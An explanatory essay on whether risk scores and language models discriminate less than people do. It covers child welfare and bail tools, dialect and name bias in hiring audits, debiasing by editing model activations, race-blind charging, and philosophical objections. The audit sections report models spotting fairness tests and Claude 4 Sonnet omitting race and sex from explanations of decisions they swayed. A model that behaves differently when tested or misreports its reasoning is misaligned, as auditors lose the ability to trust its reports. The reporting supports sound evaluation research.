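For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams discussed 207 reports, some with a similar tool and some without. Workers noticed very high and very low scores but mostly disregarded those in the middle. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who were later placed outside the home, but workers discussed only the score.

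When a score conflicted with the workers' view, they usually explained it away. In one case they dismissed a score of 19 because the family's troubles were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. Some of these objections were sound, since the tool could not take the current allegation into account, but others were guesses about a formula the workers didn't understand. The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. The scores were 16 and 20, and both times the team became more willing to investigate.

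A tool that changes so few decisions can do little to widen or narrow a racial gap. The score seems to have mattered more in Grimon and Mills's trial, perhaps because of when workers saw it. Teams in that trial looked at the score after hearing the allegation and before deliberating, so it could shape their discussion. Workers in Douglas County were supposed to form a view before checking the score, which made it easy to treat as a second opinion.

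### Conditions that favour less discrimination

Predicting a trustworthy outcome protects people from false predictions but does not guarantee a smaller gap between groups. Mortgage default is a more trustworthy outcome than an arrest or a child's removal, yet more accurate predictions of default still raised average prices for black and Hispanic borrowers in Fuster and colleagues' simulations. The choice of outcome matters most when the people suspected of bias also create the record, as when a firm's interviewers decide who counts as a good candidate. An independent measure, such as hospital visits, at least lets researchers check whether a tool helps anyone.

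Automation reduces discrimination most clearly where employees had wide discretion and little legitimate reason to use it, as with pandemic loans. It helps less when the firm has its own reason to treat customers differently. For example, if a mortgage lender replaces its loan officers with software programmed to charge each customer as much as they will accept, the discretion moves from the branch to head office.

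When people could override the tool, Allegheny's workers reduced a disparity in its scores, while Kentucky's judges created one among defendants with the same score. This may be partly because Allegheny's screeners work in one central office under the same rule for high scores, whereas Kentucky's judges differed from place to place in how far they followed the recommendation. An override is also harder in Allegheny, where a supervisor must approve it, than in Kentucky, where a judge could write "flight risk" on a form. But a default that is hard to override protects families only if the score is sound, and Allegheny's workers had good reasons to doubt some of the scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a study of a period when a technical fault gave screeners some wrong scores. Screeners were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, although nobody had told them which scores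 were wrong.

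## Language models that can read social signals

The PSA would give the 21-year-old shoplifter the same score whatever his name was, because its points table doesn't include names. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, could read the whole police report. Like the neural network that read mugshots, it can pick up salient cues that a points table leaves out, which here could include his name, his address, his school or the way he speaks in a quoted statement.

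### The same message in two dialects

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models judge people by dialect. They compared 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English, such as "They be feelin too real" and "they feel too real". They also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects and pooled the results. None of their prompts mentioned the speaker's race.

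The researchers placed each tweet in an unfinished sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be" and measured the probability each model gave to various adjectives as the next word. The 12 models ranged from GPT-2 to a 2023 version of GPT-4. For GPT-4, the adjectives most strongly linked to African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked it openly about African Americans, the top adjectives were all favourable, including "intelligent" and "brilliant".

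The models also linked African American English to less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and standard English to jobs such as professor or economist. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases with African American English and 62.1% with standard English. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, they favoured the death penalty over life in prison in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English.

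These percentages show that dialect alone could change a model's decision, but they don't predict real sentences, because no court would decide a murder case from a tweet.

Hofmann and colleagues also conclude that the models' hidden stereotypes were more negative than any that experimenters had recorded in people. But the human studies, which began in 1933, asked Americans to describe African Americans as a group, not to judge a speaker by dialect. When the researchers asked the models directly about African Americans, most gave more favourable answers than people had in any of those studies. In one experiment that Hofmann and colleagues cite, human listeners also judged a black speaker giving an alibi to be more criminal and less trustworthy when he used African American English. Nobody gave the models and the listeners the same test, so it is unclear which are more prejudiced.

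#### Later models

The dialect effect persists in some newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, from 1 to 5. All three models rated the standard English versions as more articulate and less rude. Most differences were small or moderate when the models rated one tweet at a time, but they usually grew when a model rated both versions together, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. An employer who asks a model to rank candidates could therefore get a larger dialect effect than one who asks it to score them separately.

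The study measured ratings of tweets, not decisions about people, and all three models date from 2024. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found a similar bias in housing-related judgements. The bias also affected Nigerian varieties of English, which suggests that models respond to a dialect's prestige as well as to its association with African Americans.

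The training data may be part of the cause. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American English makes up at most 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, and automated filters for quality and offensive language remove a disproportionate share of it. Developers then use a reward model, a program that scores possible answers, to steer the language model towards answers people prefer. In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire, Aysola and colleagues found that reward models often gave lower scores to text in African American English and matched human preferences less accurately when scoring it.

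Kondapally and colleagues tried to remove the effect by training Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions of a tweet the same rating. The training narrowed the gap in ratings for about half of the traits but widened it for others, including intelligence.

### Names on job applications

Tests that change only an applicant's name have produced very different results. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for entry-level jobs. The two applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively black one. The models answered yes or no when asked whether the employer should call each applicant. A separate test compared men's and women's names.

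The table gives the results for five of the models, in percentage points. A minus sign means the model favoured black or female names.

| Model | Advantage for white names | Advantage for men's names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |

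GPT-3.5-turbo gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of pairs. In the rest, it favoured the white name 953 times and the black name 443 times. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured black names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no significant difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to reduce prejudice in models first reversed the bias and then shrank it. But they tested only one model from 2023 and did not compare training methods.

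Their study also offers the closest comparison with human recruiters, because it copies the design of a field experiment. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies and found that white names had an advantage of 1.6 percentage points in callbacks. By that measure, GPT-3.5-turbo discriminated slightly more than the employers, while many later models had smaller gaps that disadvantaged white names. The comparison is rough, because the models and the employers did not see the same applications. A gap in percentage points also matters more when callbacks are rare. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's earlier experiment, white names had a 50% advantage in callbacks, but the gap was only 3.2 percentage points.

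An average for each race can also hide opposite effects on men and women. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an audit in which Jiafu An and colleagues used more than 360,000 randomised résumés. Leading models, including GPT-4o, scored black men too low and black women too high. If a model scored black men 2 points too low and black women 2 points too high, a test that combined the sexes would find no racial gap.

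### Realistic instructions

The instructions that accompany a résumé can also affect whether a model discriminates. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) first tested simple prompts that told models not to discriminate. With these prompts, models such as GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash treated black and white names almost equally. The researchers then kept the warning but added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of black or female candidates.

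The praise for diversity in the company descriptions does not seem to explain the gaps. When Karvonen and Marks deleted every such phrase from Meta's description, the gaps stayed about the same size.

The models also responded to cues other than names. The researchers replaced the names with membership in a college's alumni network. Candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically black, had an advantage over candidates linked to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges may also differ in prestige, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race.

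Removing names from résumés does not remove all cues to an applicant's background. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that nine models could recover applicants' cultural background from anonymised résumés about 76% of the time, even though every résumé listed the same languages. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), 18 models ranked eight groups in broadly similar orders based on subtle cultural markers in anonymised résumés. If many employers use such models, the same applicants could be at a disadvantage with all those employers. This is less likely when recruiters have different prejudices.

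A model's explanation of its decision is a poor way to detect whether race or sex influenced it. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's apparent race or sex, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

#### Removing race inside the model

Because instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' internal calculations. As a model reads, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, v. The researchers averaged these lists over texts about black people and over texts about white people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, that carries information about race. They then moved every list to the same position along that direction:

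v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the list's position along the race direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If the averages are 2 and 4, b is 3, so résumés at 4.5 and 1.5 both move to 3. The rest of the information in each list stays the same. The researchers did the same for sex.

In the open models tested, this reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also reduced the effect of the college networks, even though the researchers had found the race direction from other texts. This suggests that the models had been reacting to race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

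An employer can do this only with access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that sell online access to models usually don't provide. The method also covers only the differences its users look for, and Karvonen and Marks did not test it on dialect, age or disability.

### Why the audits disagree

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the form of the question explains the conflicting results. They sent five models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) 40,726 requests about applications for jobs, loans and emergency medical care. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants at once.

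None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correcting for their number. Hiring decisions for black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, well within the range of chance. Black names may have had an advantage of 0.05 points on the five-point rating scale. For hiring rankings, the researchers could rule out a penalty as large as one reported in an earlier audit of charitable aid, but their data on loans and medical care were too imprecise to rule one out.

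In the rankings, being listed first helped an applicant about as much as, or more than, any demographic difference the researchers measured. In an audit that happened to list white applicants first, an effect of order could therefore look like racial bias.

Models can also recognise when they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them four applications that were identical except for the names, the models always ranked them equally and usually described the request as a test of fairness or bias. But they also ranked applications equally when only a hobby differed, so a tie is little evidence of how they would treat real candidates. The researchers therefore relied on disguised rankings, in which the applications differed in quality and each race appeared equally often at each level of quality. When asked an open question about the purpose of these requests, the models described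 only 2% of them as fairness tests.

Vohra and Ravikiran's result is good evidence that differences between names are small in five recent models, but only under simple instructions. Karvonen and Marks also found almost no gap with simple instructions, and large gaps appeared only when they added company details. We therefore can't infer that the gaps would stay small in the five newer models if such details were added.

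The type of cue probably matters too. Developers can easily find and correct a model's response to a black name or the word "black", and may overcorrect. They are less likely to test for dialect. This would explain why a model might favour black applicants in one audit and penalise speakers of African American English in another, although no study has tested the explanation directly.

Some effects do not favour any group on average. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, examined nearly a million résumé summaries by four models. Changing the name on a résumé hardly affected the facts in its summary, but it sometimes changed how warmly the model described the candidate. In simulated hiring, these changes helped some candidates and hurt others, so an audit of average gaps could miss them.

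A human recruiter who makes the final decision may not correct a biased model. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* also describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with advice from a simulated model that favoured certain races. Even when its bias was moderate, they followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

### Hiding race from prosecutors

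Software that recognises signs of race can also remove them before a person makes a decision. Since January 2025, California has required prosecutors to make an initial decision about whether to charge someone after reading a police report without names, skin colour or explicit mentions of race. They then read the full file and make a final decision. According to *Justice without Sight?*, they must document any change between the two decisions, and each office can exempt crimes such as homicide.

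In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested bc2, a program they developed to remove this information with a language model. Prosecutors used it in at least 119,030 cases in 2025. It also removes hair and eye colour, addresses, neighbourhoods and the names of businesses, although the law does not require this.

The researchers ran bc2 on 1,067 police reports from across the country and used a stronger language model to look for anything it had missed. They used a sample of human checks to correct for that model's mistakes. In 3.3% of reports, bc2 had left in at least one item that the law requires to be removed. The figure rises to 6.7% when locations are included. An earlier version had missed something in 30% of reports, partly because it overlooked abbreviations such as "B/M" for a black man. The researchers used the same reports to find these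 faults and to test the improved version, so its error rate may be somewhat higher on new reports.

Even a perfectly redacted report can contain clues to a person's race. The researchers used a language model to rate these clues in 1,445 reports, then trained simple statistical models on the ratings to predict whether the person arrested was white. The table gives the models' AUC for comparisons between people arrested in the same county.

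| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full report | 0.82 |
| Report without the items the law covers | 0.70 |
| Report without the further items bc2 removes | 0.63 |
| Basic facts such as the county and alleged offence | 0.53 |

The law thus leaves much information about race in the report, and bc2's extra redactions remove about 43% of what remains beyond the basic facts. These figures assume that the program misses nothing. bc2 deliberately leaves some clues in. For example, it does not rewrite a victim's words in African American English, because they may be important evidence.

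Experienced prosecutors might be better or worse than a model at guessing race. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier pilot in which a member of the research team guessed from redacted reports whether a case involved a black suspect. The person's AUC was 0.65 when judging each report separately and 0.70 when comparing two reports. A machine-learning model with the same information reached 0.75.

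#### Whether charging decisions changed

The pilot in one large district attorney's office covered just over 400 redacted reviews. Prosecutors eventually charged 57% of the redacted cases and 52% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the cases, redaction had no significant effect on charging, either overall or by race, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. There may also have been little bias to remove, because the office's earlier decisions showed no significant racial difference between similar cases.

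The pilot's design could also limit the effect of hiding race. After seeing the full file, including the suspect's race, prosecutors changed their initial decision in about 35% of cases, though they had to explain each change.

Evidence of bias in charging elsewhere is mixed. In an experiment cited by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, Christopher Robertson and colleagues gave prosecutors written cases, randomly varied the suspect's race, and found no evidence of bias. But Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi studied 36,659 people in federal courts and traced much of the racial gap in sentences to prosecutors' choice of charges.

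Hiding race could even do harm. Walia and colleagues warn that prosecutors in a county where most suspects belong to a disadvantaged group may assume that every suspect does, and treat everyone more harshly. Employers seem to have made a similar assumption about applicants when "ban the box" laws hid criminal records.

A larger trial should give a better answer. In *Blind Justice*, Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered a plan to randomly assign about 49,000 cases in five offices to redacted or ordinary review. They assumed that prosecutors charge black and Hispanic people 2.75 percentage points more often than white people. A trial of this size would have about an 81% chance of detecting a 90% reduction in that gap, but could easily miss a smaller one. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that a randomised trial of race-blind charging had recently finished, but they gave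 no results.

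## Moral objections that remain if algorithms discriminate less

According to Picard and colleagues' figures for New York, a rule that jailed only the highest risk group would have sent about half as many harmless black defendants to jail as the judges did. A city that has to choose between the two has a good reason to prefer the rule. But a man wrongly jailed under the rule can still object that the city locked him up for a crime he was never going to commit. The fact that judges would have jailed twice as many people like him does not answer his objection.

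The city is comparing the available ways of deciding to find which discriminates least, while the man is asking whether it is just for the state to treat him this way, for these reasons, at all.

### The case for comparing

A bail hearing has to end with a decision, so if a court rejects an algorithm, the judge still has to make a prediction without it, and any bias she has remains. If she jails a low-risk black defendant because of an exaggerated stereotype, the principle that kept the algorithm out of court does not help him. An objection that applies equally to the judge and the algorithm is also no reason to prefer the judge.

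In *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (2014), Sonja Starr calls this the "So what else is new?" defence. She replies that a risk score can change how much weight a judge gives to risk, as well as how accurately the judge estimates it. A judge who would have thought mainly about blame may think mainly about danger after seeing a score. In a small experiment, Starr gave people two versions of the same crime. Those who saw only the facts gave the longer sentence to the more blameworthy offender, while those who also saw risk scores gave it to the riskier one. She calls the result tentative because judges in real cases might act differently.

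If she is right, the fair comparison is between judges who have the score and judges who don't, not just between the judge's predictions and the tool's.

The result also depends on which options a city considers. In New York, jailing only people with serious charges, a rule that needs no risk score, would have detained about as many black defendants as jailing only the highest-risk group, with half the racial gap.

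The comparative standard seems right for a court that must choose between two methods this year. But the better method may still be unacceptable, and a court can make almost any tool look good by comparing it only with a bad judge.

### Poverty, sex and family background

Starr objects mainly to the information that some sentencing tools use. By 2014, courts in at least 20 states were using risk scores in sentencing. Besides criminal history, the scores often included sex, age, marital status, work and education, and some included family background or neighbourhood. Pennsylvania's planned tool added points for living in the counties that contain Philadelphia and Pittsburgh. In Missouri, a 20-year-old who had left school early and had no job could never score better than "average" risk, even with no criminal record and a minor offence.

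Starr argues that judges who follow such tools punish people for being poor, and that this is "almost surely unconstitutional". In *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983), a man on probation had lost his job and could not pay his fine. Georgia sent him to prison, arguing partly that poverty made him more likely to offend, and cited studies linking unemployment to crime. The Supreme Court ruled that the state could not classify him as dangerous by "lumping him together with other poor persons".

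Defenders of the tools answer that leaving out a predictive fact is unfair too. Suppose that, among people with a certain record, 40% of men and 20% of women reoffend. If the two groups are the same size, a score that ignores sex gives everyone a risk of 30%. This overstates the women's risk by half, and they then serve longer sentences because the men reoffend more often.

Starr replies that the Supreme Court rejected this reasoning in *Craig v. Boren* (1976), which concerned a law that set a higher drinking age for men. Although police had arrested 2% of young men for drunk driving and only 0.18% of young women, the Court struck down the law. On her reading, nobody has a right to a favourable generalisation about their sex or has to bear an unfavourable one. In Loomis's case, however, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted COMPAS's use of sex because it made the predictions more accurate.

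Some reformers would use risk scores only to shorten sentences. Starr objects that this would benefit people with jobs and diplomas, while the Missouri school-leaver would never qualify.

She also argues that the tools predict the wrong thing. Suppose one man has a 60% chance of reoffending whether he gets prison or probation. Another has a 40% chance after probation and a 25% chance after prison. A judge who sentenced by risk score would send the first man to prison, but prison would lower only the second man's chance of reoffending. Locking up the first man would still prevent crimes while he is inside, so his risk is relevant, but the score doesn't measure what a longer sentence would achieve. According to *Punishing Risk* (2018), the tools' creators warn that they did not design them to help decide how long a sentence should be.

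Designers can meet much of this objection by removing particular inputs. Starr thinks the contested facts add little accuracy, and the PSA's developers found the same when they dropped interview answers about work and family. The PSA doesn't use sex either. A judge who knows that a defendant is unemployed can't forget it. On this point a well-chosen tool can be good in itself, as well as better than a judge, though the PSA still adds points for youth. Starr considers age easier to defend in court than sex or poverty, but she opposes using it because the burden falls mostly on poor young men of colour.

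### Criminal history as a stand-in for race

Removing those inputs leaves a tool that relies mostly on criminal history. Harcourt (2015), in *Risk as a Proxy for Race*, argues that this is no improvement, because criminal history has itself become a proxy for race. He criticizes the hope that risk scores will reduce the American prison population by identifying people who can safely be released. According to Marquette University Law School's *Racial Disparities and Risk Assessment* (2010), he fears that those released will be disproportionately white.

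Suppose a prison holds 500 black and 500 white inmates. Because of their records, 30% of the black inmates and 50% of the white inmates count as low risk. If the state releases all the low-risk inmates, 350 black and 250 white inmates remain. There are 150 fewer black people in prison, but the black share of inmates has risen from 50% to 58%.

Harcourt doesn't think the benefits justify that rise. He also expects a "ratchet effect", in which people in the high-risk category fall further behind in work, education and family life. He admits that scores give officials political protection when they release people, as scores seem to have done in Kentucky. But in an earlier version of the argument, he says he would rather send fewer people to prison in the first place (Harcourt, 2010).

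Judges and sentencing guidelines also count criminal history, so the problem would remain if a court stopped using the tool. Criminal history can also correlate with race without being merely a proxy for it. The American Judges Association's *Risk, Race & Recidivism* (2015) summarises a study of 34,794 federal offenders by Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp. In that study, criminal history accounted for most of the racial difference in risk scores, but it also helped predict later arrests among both black and white offenders. Because the study's outcome was arrests, unequal policing could still explain part of this link.

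Harcourt overstates his case when he writes that the tools will "unquestionably" worsen the racial imbalance. The effect depends on whom officials would have released without a score, and a parole board that relied on stereotypes might have released even fewer black inmates. A black prisoner who gets out early would also presumably care more about his release than about the racial make-up of those who remain.

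### Treating people as individuals

Many people first object to a risk score because it judges them by what others did. Munch and Knudsen illustrate this objection in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups* with a college admissions officer who rejects Muhammad because his name suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate, and who hardly looks at the rest of his application.

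The usual reply is that all prediction involves grouping people. *Differences that make a difference* describes profiling as a universal feature of human thought that predates computers. A judge who trusts a defendant because he has a steady job is relying on how others with steady jobs behaved. If it were always morally wrong to judge people by group averages, it would be wrong to predict anything about a stranger.

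Starr makes a more careful version of the complaint. She argues that a group's average can be estimated precisely and still be a poor predictor for one person. In her simulated sample of 400 people, the 95% confidence interval for the women's average height was 64.5 to 65.3 inches, but only 13.5% of the women had heights in that range. Likewise, a tool's developers may know that about 48% of people with a certain score are arrested again and still have little idea whether a particular defendant will be. That is a good reason to be modest about scores, but a judge without one is no more certain and has no measured rate to remind her of her uncertainty.

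Philosophers have therefore tried to say what treating someone as an individual requires, if it allows the use of statistics. According to Munch and Knudsen, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's answer is that the decision-maker must use all the relevant information, statistical or not, that is reasonably available. The admissions officer fails this test because he ignored the application. A court would fail it by jailing people on the PSA score alone, without considering what the lawyers said, or by refusing to look at a useful score.

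Benjamin Eidelson objects that this turns a special kind of wrong into ordinary carelessness with evidence. He thinks the wrong is failing to respect someone as an autonomous person, who can choose to act differently from his group or his own past. This would explain why it seems worse to count a father's prison sentence against a defendant than to count a court date the defendant missed. Munch and Knudsen reply that a state can violate someone's autonomy, for instance by wrongly locking him up, without failing to see him as an individual. Beeghly, in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, rejects the idea that stereotyping is wrong because it fails to treat people as individuals.

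The dispute has practical consequences even if it is never settled. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition supports giving the judge a score but still holding a real hearing. Eidelson's supports choosing tools that rely on what people did rather than where they come from. Neither definition favors a judge without a score over a judge with one.

### Accurate facts that past wrongs produced

A fact can be true and predictive and still be the result of an injustice. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) gives the example of a life insurer that charges a woman more because her partner has abused her. Abused women are more likely to die during the policy's term, so the price is accurate, but it adds a financial loss to the abuse. Hellman argues that decision-makers compound an injustice when they take the wrong or its direct effects as their reason for acting and thereby make the victim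 worse off.

In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2017) traces this duty to a 1969 case about a paper company's seniority system. The company had kept black workers out of its better jobs, so they lacked the seniority that it later required for promotion. The seniority records were correct, but the court stopped the company from using them this way.

An arrest record can involve two different problems. Suppose two 19-year-olds both smoke marijuana, and police arrest only the one whose street they patrol heavily. If the two men behave the same way afterwards, his record makes the arrested man look riskier than he is. This is label bias or something close to it, and better data would correct it. But suppose he loses his job because of the arrest, and being out of work raises his chance of committing a crime to 30%, while the other man's stays at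 20%. Better data would then show that he is riskier. Jailing him because of that risk would add to the harm the police did.

A judge who detains a defendant because of an unjust arrest compounds the injustice just as a court using a score would. The judge may have an advantage, because she can ask how the arrest came about and discount it, while a tool counts every such arrest the same way. But the tool's designers can leave out marijuana arrests for everyone and measure how much accuracy it loses, whereas nobody can check whether a judge has really disregarded an arrest. Hellman worries that growing reliance on data will compound more injustice, but she accepts that developers could direct machine learning to find predictors with less injustice behind them.

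Other considerations can outweigh Hellman's principle. If a court releases 100 men with a 30% risk of committing a crime instead of 100 men with a 20% risk, about ten more men will commit crimes, and the victims' interests count too. Hellman expects the principle to matter mainly in close cases.

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that compounding an earlier injustice is a separate wrong. He imagines a parole board that uses a personality test to predict violence. Childhood abuse has raised one prisoner's score, but the board would care about the score whatever had caused it. Eidelson thinks the board owes this prisoner what it owes anyone equally badly off, equally dangerous and equally responsible for his situation. He thinks the real problem is the harm that follows when race is correlated with poverty and imprisonment.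 People form stereotypes, whole neighbourhoods lose opportunities, and accurate decisions keep the pattern going.

The two views have different implications for a white man who has a record only because a police officer framed him. Hellman's principle gives the court a reason to discount the record, while Eidelson's concern about racial patterns does not. The reverse holds for a black man whose record is not the result of injustice. Hellman has replied that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions. Aarhus University's *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* reports that Lippert-Rasmussen also thinks Hellman's principle gets some of its appeal from a different duty.

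Both objections remain when predictions improve, and this matters more for the choice between judges and tools than the disagreement between the two views. If a tool measures the effects of past injustice more accurately than a judge does, its scores may reflect more of those effects, even if it was built without prejudice.

### One model instead of many judges

A faulty model can affect everyone its users assess, whereas a judge who dislikes beards can affect only the defendants in her own courtroom. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that one employer who rejects applicants for a silly reason does not usually wrong them, provided the reason isn't something like race, because they can try elsewhere. But if the same reason shuts applicants out of most jobs, they argued, the applicants lose something important, and the employers need a better justification.

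Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, almost no qualified applicant is rejected by all ten. But if they all use the same model, the same 10% are rejected every time. Buying models from different companies may not help, because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. Creel and Hellman suggest choosing at random, for each decision, among several models that perform about equally well. This would spread the errors across more applicants without making employers' decisions much less accurate.

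The objection is weaker for bail, because a defendant gets one judge and can't apply to ten courts. His freedom may depend on whether that judge is strict or lenient. A single model would remove this element of chance, but it would also wrongly jail some people every time. A comparison of 100 harmless people with five bail hearings each shows this effect. In both rows, each round of hearings wrongly sends 20 of the 100 to jail.

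| Who decides | Wrongly jailed at least once | Wrongly jailed all five times | Total wrongful detentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges whose errors are unrelated | 67 people | almost nobody | 100 |
| One model that repeats its errors | 20 people | 20 people | 100 |

The number of wrongful detentions is the same, but the model concentrates them on 20 people. That is worse if a fifth wrongful detention does more damage than a first, as it might for someone who keeps losing jobs and homes.

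The first row makes the judges look better than they are, because their errors are related. Most of New York's judges were harsher on black defendants than on equally risky white ones, so a black defendant who drew a different judge would probably have met the same bias. Scale is therefore a stronger objection to a model's odd mistakes than to its racial ones, which human decision-makers already repeat across courtrooms and offices. A shared model is also easier to fix. The manufacturer of the hospital algorithm could test one new outcome for all its patients, whereas a court would have to change each biased judge separately. But until someone checks the model for an error, that error affects everyone it scores.
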